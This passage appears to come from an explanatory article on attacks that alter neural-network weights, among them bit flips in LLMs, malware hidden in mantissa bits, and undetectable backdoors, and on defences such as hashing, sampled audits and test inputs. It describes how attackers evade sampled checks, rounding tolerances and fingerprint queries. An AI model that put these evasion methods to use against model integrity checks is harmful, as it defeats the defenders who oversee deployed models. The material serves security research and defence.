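Such bits are extremely rare. Liu and Chen flipped each bit in the linear layers of four 8-bit models with a probability of 0.03%, and repeated this 1,000 times per model. A trial failed if perplexity rose above 100. In Qwen2.5-7B, each trial flipped about 15.7 million bits, and 3.4% of trials failed. Llama-2-7B had almost as many flips per trial and failed once. The greedy search pushed each of eight models past the same threshold with 2 to 18 chosen flips.

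The failure rate gives a rough idea of how many ruinous bits there are. If each failure in Qwen2.5-7B came from hitting one such bit, the model would have about 115 of them out of some 52 billion bits, since 115 × 0.03% is about 3.4%.

Changes to low-order bits are safer still, even when they affect every weight. In *GrayShield*, Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026) studied malware that criminals could hide in a model's 32-bit weights. They wrote two malware files into the last 4 to 23 mantissa bits of the weights of four Transformers, two for text and two for images. The sign and exponent stayed the same, so overwriting the last $x$ bits changes a weight by less than $2^{x-23}$ of its size.

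| Mantissa bits overwritten | Limit on the change to one weight | Largest relative l2 change to the model | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.8% | 0.07% | none measurable |
| 19 | 6.25% | 0.5% | 0.78 points at most |
| 23 | 100% | 8.5% | 0.78 points at most |

The larger file has about 73 million bits, so it fills the last 19 bits of nearly 4 million weights, or all 23 mantissa bits of about 3 million. The largest drop in accuracy in any test was 0.78 percentage points, or four of the 512 test inputs.

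To remove the malware, Foundjem and colleagues overwrote the last 19 bits of every attention and feed-forward weight, about 85 million weights in BERT. Accuracy rose by 0.10 points on average, less than the effect of one test input. Rounding these weights to 8 bits instead lowered accuracy by 0.07 to 0.17 points. All four models are small by current standards and the tasks have only two or ten classes, so a harder task might reveal more damage.

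Rounding is harmless even though its l2 norm can be larger than that of a ruinous flip. Llama-2-7B's ruinous bit is in a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights. Rounding a weight to the nearest multiple of a step Δ produces an error spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, so the l2 norm of the error over n weights is about

$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{n}{12}}\approx 1{,}182\,\Delta$$

Flipping a weight's sign bit moves that weight by 128 rounding steps. Rounding changes nearly 17 million weights in the same matrix and, if the matrix's rows have similar step sizes, moves the matrix nine times as far as the flip does. The rounded model still has a perplexity of 5.18, but the flip raises it to 21,800.

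The rounding errors have so little effect because they are all small and have random signs, so they mostly cancel when a neuron adds up its inputs. The flip, by contrast, puts its whole change on the weight that multiplies the largest activation.

### Making a network harder to ruin

Limiting neurons' outputs helps against exponent flips. Hong and colleagues capped the outputs in an ImageNet AlexNet at 6, which reduced the share of vulnerable parameters from 47% to 3% but lowered accuracy from 56.5% to 39.8%. Setting each layer's cap to the largest output seen in normal use avoided the loss of accuracy and still reduced the vulnerable share to 5%. In VGG-16, caps set this way reduced the share from 41% to 12%.

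Another defence is to protect only the most important weights, for example by storing extra copies of their sign bits. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* tests this against the greedy search with up to ten flips. The table shows the average share of accuracy lost.

| Network | No protection | 0.001% of weights protected | 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0% |
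| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |

Protecting just 0.001% of ResNet-50's weights, about 250 of them, more than halved the damage. An attacker with more than ten flips might still find enough unprotected weights, and MobileNet-V2 remained vulnerable even with 1% of its weights protected.

Liu and Chen instead spread each large activation over many channels. Their defence uses a rotation matrix Q, for which $QQ^\top$ is the identity, so for activations X and weights W

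$$XW=(XQ)(Q^\top W)$$

The model stores $Q^\top W$ instead of W and rotates the activations as it runs, which leaves the output unchanged apart from rounding. In Llama-2-7B, the activation that multiplies the weight containing the ruinous bit reaches 9.44. Spreading it evenly over 4,096 channels divides it by √4096 = 64, so it contributes about 0.15 to each. The weight change from a bit flip on any one channel is then multiplied by a much smaller activation.

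Without the rotation, the greedy search needed at most 18 flips to push each of the eight models past a perplexity of 100. With it, the search needed 79 flips for OPT-125M and 99 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 100 flips were not enough for the other six. On five of those six, a simpler rotation that other researchers had designed for compressing models also withstood 100 flips, so the new method's advantage is clearest on the smallest models. In the four models that Liu and Chen timed, the new method slowed prompt processing by 5% to 14% and the generation of each token by 0.5% to 10%.

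The defence covers only the weights of linear layers. An attacker could still change other parameters, such as the scale factors that convert stored integers back into weights. Changing one scale factor can affect a whole group of weights.

### Count, size or position

The rotation also shows that the number of changes means little by itself. Liu and Chen calculated the changes needed to reproduce each of the three ruinous flips in a rotated model. For Llama-2-7B, it took 12,197 bit flips in 4,095 weights, and perplexity rose to 29,400, similar to the 21,800 caused by the original flip. A rotation does not change the length of a vector, so the two changes have the same l2 norm, apart from rounding. The count rose from one weight to 4,095 because the rotated model stores the same function in a different form. Other attacks on the rotated model might need fewer flips, so 12,197 does not measure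 its overall security.

Position is the best predictor of the three, at least when the number format keeps weights within their normal range. The curvature formula for sign flips shows why. For small changes δ to a trained network, and ignoring interactions between weights, it becomes

$$\Delta\text{loss}\approx\tfrac12\sum_i H_i\,\delta_i^2$$

In real networks, a few weights matter far more than the rest, so an attacker who finds them can do more damage with a smaller change. If every weight had the same curvature, the damage would depend only on the l2 norm of the change, not on how many weights were changed. The change to the critical weights must also be large enough, since overwriting the low-order digits of every weight alters them too and does no visible harm. Exponent flips change a weight so much that the formula no longer applies, and flipping even a randomly chosen weight can be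 enough to ruin the network.

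## Are small or sparse changes harder to detect?

Small or sparse changes are harder to detect with some checks but not others. An exact comparison with a trusted copy detects one flipped bit as reliably as a rewritten layer. Checks that allow for rounding error can miss small changes, and tests of the network's answers can miss changes of any size that don't affect the tested answers.

### Exact comparison

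A defender who has a trusted copy of the weights can detect any change, regardless of its l0 count or norms, by comparing the current weights with the copy bit by bit. Storing a cryptographic hash of the trusted weights removes the need to keep the full copy. The hash is a short string computed from the weights, and in practice any change to them produces a different string. The defender only has to keep the correct hash where the attacker can't alter it. This check also detects harmless changes, such as overwritten low-order digits.

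The main drawback is the added computing time, because the computer has to read every weight. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for auditing cloud companies that fine-tune and run models for clients. AFTUNE splits each array of numbers into chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel on the graphics processor, and then hashes the list of results. Together, its hashing and record-keeping lengthened the fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 11% to 28%, depending on the settings.

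A hash also reflects the weights only at the moment the computer reads them. If an attacker causes memory faults that change the weights after the model has loaded, the file on disk still has the correct hash. To detect the change, the defender has to hash the weights in memory while the model is running.

The number of changes matters when an attacker uses memory faults, because the attacker has to cause each bit flip physically. More flips take longer and leave more traces, such as unusual memory activity. A longer attack is also more likely to overlap with a check. An attacker who can replace the whole model file doesn't have this problem, because the replacement takes about as long whether one weight differs or all of them do.

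### Checking a sample of blocks

To save time, a defender can divide the work into blocks and check a random sample. If the attacker has altered k blocks and the defender checks a share π of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is about

$$1-(1-\pi)^k$$

In AFTUNE, a block is a group of neighbouring layers over a group of training steps. Suppose there are 1,000 blocks and the client checks ten. The client has a 65% chance of catching the company if it has tampered with 100 blocks, but only a 1% chance if it has tampered with one.

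The formula doesn't include the number of changed parameters. An attacker who rewrites 10,000 weights within one block escapes detection 99% of the time, but one who changes a single weight in each of 100 blocks escapes only 35% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore expect a rational attacker to concentrate the changes in as few blocks as possible. The client can respond by drawing new samples or by always checking the blocks that matter most, as long as the company can't predict the choice.

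### Allowing for rounding error

Exact comparison requires knowing the correct weights in advance, and a client who outsources fine-tuning doesn't know them. A dishonest company could alter the weights during training and report the hash of the altered version, which the delivered weights would then match.

AFTUNE therefore also repeats part of the computation. It does this inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that the company can't tamper with even though it owns the machine. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, so the repeated result y′ rarely equals the recorded result y exactly. The check passes if the relative l2 error is below a tolerance τ:

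$$\frac{\lVert y'-y\rVert_2}{\lVert y\rVert_2}\le\tau$$

Small changes are harder for this check to detect, so penalising the l2 norm of the change helps an attacker. Jin and colleagues tested whether such an attacker could stay below the tolerance. They used gradient descent with an l2 penalty to find parameter changes that either caused a wrong output for one chosen input or planted a backdoor. They let the search change every parameter and optimised each attack for a single sample, both of which help to keep the change small. The successful attacks on language and vision models still needed relative l2 changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors, even in BF16.

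These attacks may not have been the smallest possible, because a penalised search can settle on a change larger than the minimum, as it did in Evans and Tanner's test. But the change found there was less than four times the minimum, and a reduction of that size would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

The tolerance has to be wider when each block covers more layers or training steps, because rounding errors accumulate over a longer computation. Larger blocks reduce AFTUNE's overhead, but the client loses some precision.

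Small changes did escape detection when Jin and colleagues altered the activations passed between blocks instead of the parameters. In BF16, many of the alterations that changed a model's answer were about as small as the rounding errors, so no tolerance could separate the two. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the rounding errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and even the smallest alteration that changed an answer was then clearly larger than them.

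A defender who sets a tolerance on the l2 norm can also miss a sparse change among many small errors. In Llama-2-7B, for example, rounding the affected matrix to 8 bits changes it about nine times as much in l2 norm as the single bit flip that ruined the model. A defender who compared the 8-bit matrix with the original and accepted that much error could therefore miss the flip.

A limit on the largest single change would easily catch the flip, because rounding moves each weight by at most half a step and the flip moves one weight 256 times as far. But an attacker can more easily evade this limit by spreading the change over many weights. Defenders can use both limits so that neither concentrated nor widespread changes have an obvious advantage.

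### Finding which part changed

Some hashes also show where in the network a change occurred. Yang and Chen (2025), in *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping*, divide a network's weights into 100 or 450 blocks. They use each block's average weight as the starting value of a chaotic map, a formula whose results diverge quickly when the starting values differ slightly. After 100 iterations, they keep the sign and first four digits of the result. A block whose digits have changed contains altered weights.

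In tests that added random noise to between 10% and 50% of the blocks in eight networks, the method located every altered block in nearly all cases and at least 99.6% of them in the rest. Without the chaotic map, it found only about half of the altered blocks in a ResNet-18 and a third in a VGG-16, probably because many changes to the averages were too small to affect the digits kept.

These tests provide little evidence about sparse attacks. A ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters has about 25,000 weights in each of 450 blocks. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight in a block typically shifts its average by about 0.0006. Adding 0.1 to a single weight shifts the average by only 0.000004. The chaotic map may amplify even this shift enough to make the change detectable, but Yang and Chen did not test this.

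A large change can also leave the average weight unchanged, which makes gradient-descent attacks on the last layer particularly hard to detect from the average. The derivatives of cross-entropy with respect to the logits always sum to zero, as in the earlier toy case, so each gradient step raises some last-layer weights by exactly as much in total as it lowers others. The smallest l2 change also preserves the average, because it subtracts from the source row what it adds to the target row.

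The last layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 5,120 weights, few enough to fit into one block. If they share a block, an attack can change all of them without changing the block's average. Rounding might still shift the average slightly and trigger the chaotic map, but a method that sensitive could also raise false alarms when another machine adds the same weights in a different order. A separate cryptographic hash for each block avoids both problems. It detects any change to the stored weights and shows which block contains it.

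Yang and Chen propose a second hash to recognise stolen copies of a network even after a thief has modified them. It uses statistics of the largest sixteenth of the weights, and it still matched after the network was fine-tuned on another dataset or had up to about 70% of its weights removed. Because it is designed to tolerate such extensive changes, it does not protect against parameter attacks.

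### Comparing answers

A customer who can only send inputs to a hosted model can't inspect its weights. But if they recorded the original model's answers, they can send the same inputs again and look for differences. The chance of finding one depends on how many answers the attack changed.

In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) measured this on nine combinations of networks and image datasets. They made five targeted attacks on each combination, changing the parameters of the source and target classes to change one image's predicted class from source to target while preserving the predictions on other images. On average, the attacks changed 0.86% of the predictions on ordinary images.

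If a share p of the answers has changed and the queries are independent, the chance that n queries all give the old answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one difference, this must be at most 0.05, so the customer needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With p = 0.0086, that means 347 queries.

Fewer queries are needed with test images built so that the model's outputs respond strongly to weight changes, for example because the original model has almost no margin on them. Hoque and colleagues compared five ways of building such images. SDBF, which adjusts an image until the highest logits are nearly equal, was the most sensitive overall. The targeted attacks changed 18.95% of the answers to SDBF images, so 15 queries would be enough.

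The table gives their measurements for four kinds of change, with the number of queries calculated from the formula.

| Change to the model | Ordinary answers changed | Queries needed | SDBF answers changed | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.24% | 1,247 | 21.36% | 13 |
| Targeted attack | 0.86% | 347 | 18.95% | 15 |
| Up to five bit flips | 2.33% | 128 | 48.01% | 5 |
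| Rounding weights to 4–8 bits | 21.09% | 13 | 66.39% | 3 |

In these results, changing fewer parameters did not reliably mean changing fewer ordinary answers. The bit-flip attack changed at most five weights, and Hoque and colleagues favoured flips that altered few predictions. The attack still changed nearly three times as many ordinary answers as the targeted attack, which could adjust thousands of parameters in a network such as ResNet-50. Part of the difference may come from storing the model in 8 bits before the flips. Fine-tuning the whole last layer changed the fewest ordinary answers, because Hoque and colleagues usually stopped as soon as one test prediction changed.

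The figure of 347 queries applies to an average attack. If half of all attacks changed 1.72% of ordinary answers and the other half changed only the answer to the attacked input, the average would be the same, but ordinary queries would catch at most half of the attacks, however many were run.

A changed answer also doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. A host that rounds the weights to save memory can change many more answers than a targeted attack does. The customer needs to know which number format the host uses and, ideally, to record the original answers with the model in that format.

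How well a test image works also depends on the kind of change. SSF, which looks for images whose outputs are sensitive to the last layer's weights, was almost as good as SDBF at exposing targeted attacks. These attacks changed 18.88% of answers on SSF's images, but bit flips changed only 0.03%, far fewer than on ordinary images.

A dishonest host may also recognise the test images and use a stored copy of the original model to answer them. Hoque and colleagues showed that this is feasible, with detectors that caught at least 96% of the test images on average when the host knew how the customer had built them.

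Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *NNTesting*, built test inputs to detect bit flips. They used the greedy search from *Bit Flip Attack* to make 1,000 damaged versions of a network, then looked for inputs on which the damaged versions' predictions differed from the intact network's. After removing redundant inputs, they detected up to 94.76% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with 140 inputs. The method doesn't read the weights, which avoids the work of inspecting a large model.

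The detection method relies on different attacks choosing similar bits. They did in the tests, where the flips were concentrated in the high-order bits of a few layers, but the same search produced both the 1,000 training examples and the 3,000 test cases. An attacker who uses another search, or who wants a single wrong answer instead of general damage, might choose bits that the method's inputs don't cover.

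Wang and colleagues also assume that an attacker flips as few bits as possible to avoid detection. But any user would soon notice a network that gives almost only wrong answers, however few bits the attacker flipped.

### What an accuracy test misses

Measuring accuracy is a weaker test than comparing individual answers. If an attack makes 50 correct answers wrong and 45 wrong answers right, 95 answers have changed, but the number of correct answers has fallen by only five. Accuracy on ordinary inputs also doesn't measure how the network behaves on unusual ones.

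Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, designed an attack to exploit this second gap. It is meant to preserve accuracy while making the network easier to fool with evasion attacks. They measured its effect by adversarial accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after an evasion attack alters each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

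The attack first changes the weights to raise the loss on altered images. It then minimises the loss on ordinary images divided by the loss on altered ones, which restores accuracy without restoring robustness. After every step, it resets any weight outside its allowed range to the nearest limit. The table compares the attack with random changes within the same limits, using a VGG-19 that Yu and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10 to resist evasion attacks.

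| Largest change to a weight | Accuracy, random | Adversarial accuracy, random | Accuracy, attack | Adversarial accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 45% | 80% | 45% |
| 2% of its value | 80% | 39% | 78% | 38% |
| 6% of its value | 79% | 36% | 76% | 22% |
| 10% of its value | 78% | 34% | 77% | 8% |

With changes of up to 10%, the attack removed most of the network's robustness but lowered its accuracy by only three points. Random changes of the same size lowered accuracy by two points but left much more of the robustness. Raising the limit from 6% to 10% increased the attacked network's accuracy by one point but reduced its adversarial accuracy from 22% to 8%. A user who monitored only accuracy would therefore not notice that the larger change was far more harmful.

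Sparser changes were easier to notice in this experiment. Yu and colleagues also tried swapping pairs of weights in 8, 12 or 16 of the network's weight matrices. In each matrix, the number of pairs swapped was at least 1% of the number of weights. These attacks left accuracy at 72% to 76% and adversarial accuracy at 22% to 27%, so they lowered accuracy more and adversarial accuracy less than the widespread changes of up to 10%. However, swapping has the advantage for the attacker of leaving the average of the weights unchanged. If both weights are in the same block, the averages that Yang and Chen use to locate tampering also stay the same.

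Other tests can expose the loss of robustness. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 77% means that at least 3% of the answers changed, so a user with the original answers would need about 100 ordinary queries for a 95% chance of finding a difference. A user without the original answers could run an evasion attack on the network and measure its adversarial accuracy, but would have to think to test for that weakness.

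### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that it can be infeasible for a defender without the original model to find a backdoor in an image classifier by studying its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result, but only for networks with a single layer of random weights.

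The proof assumes that a problem called sparse PCA detection is hard. The task is to tell whether a set of random vectors varies equally in every direction or slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. "Hard" means that no efficient algorithm can do this reliably when the extra variation is weak enough. Nobody has proved this, but it follows from a widely believed conjecture that it is hard to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network.

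Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish the backdoored model from a clean copy of the original with random Gaussian noise added to its weights, even if the algorithm can read every weight and run the model on any input. Choudhary and colleagues also show that the noisy copy almost always gives the same answers as the original if the original has a sufficient margin on nearly all inputs and the noise is small enough. A detector that flags the backdoored model must therefore flag harmless noisy models almost as often.

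The noise also increases the number of changed weights in the backdoored model. The difficulty of recognising a pattern, rather than a low l0 count, protects the model against detection.

Three existing backdoor detectors did little better than chance in experiments on nine combinations of networks and datasets. Their average advantage (the share of backdoored models they flagged minus the share of clean models they flagged) was 0.12, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

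The theorem describes what happens as the layers become ever wider, but gives no minimum width. For some of the tested networks, a simple accuracy test would often have distinguished the backdoored model from the noisy clean one. On CIFAR-10, the clean ResNet-18 with added noise averaged 86.8% accuracy, the same as the original, while the backdoored version averaged 78.3%. The gap was much smaller for a vision transformer, which scored 97.5% with noise alone and 97.3% with the backdoor.

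A defender who has a trusted copy of the original model, or its hash, can reject both the backdoored model and the noisy clean one, because both differ from the original. Choudhary and colleagues point out that knowing the original weights doesn't help to tell these two models apart, but the defender doesn't need to. This check doesn't work if an untrusted publisher planted the backdoor before releasing the first version, because a matching hash then shows only that the download is the file the publisher released.
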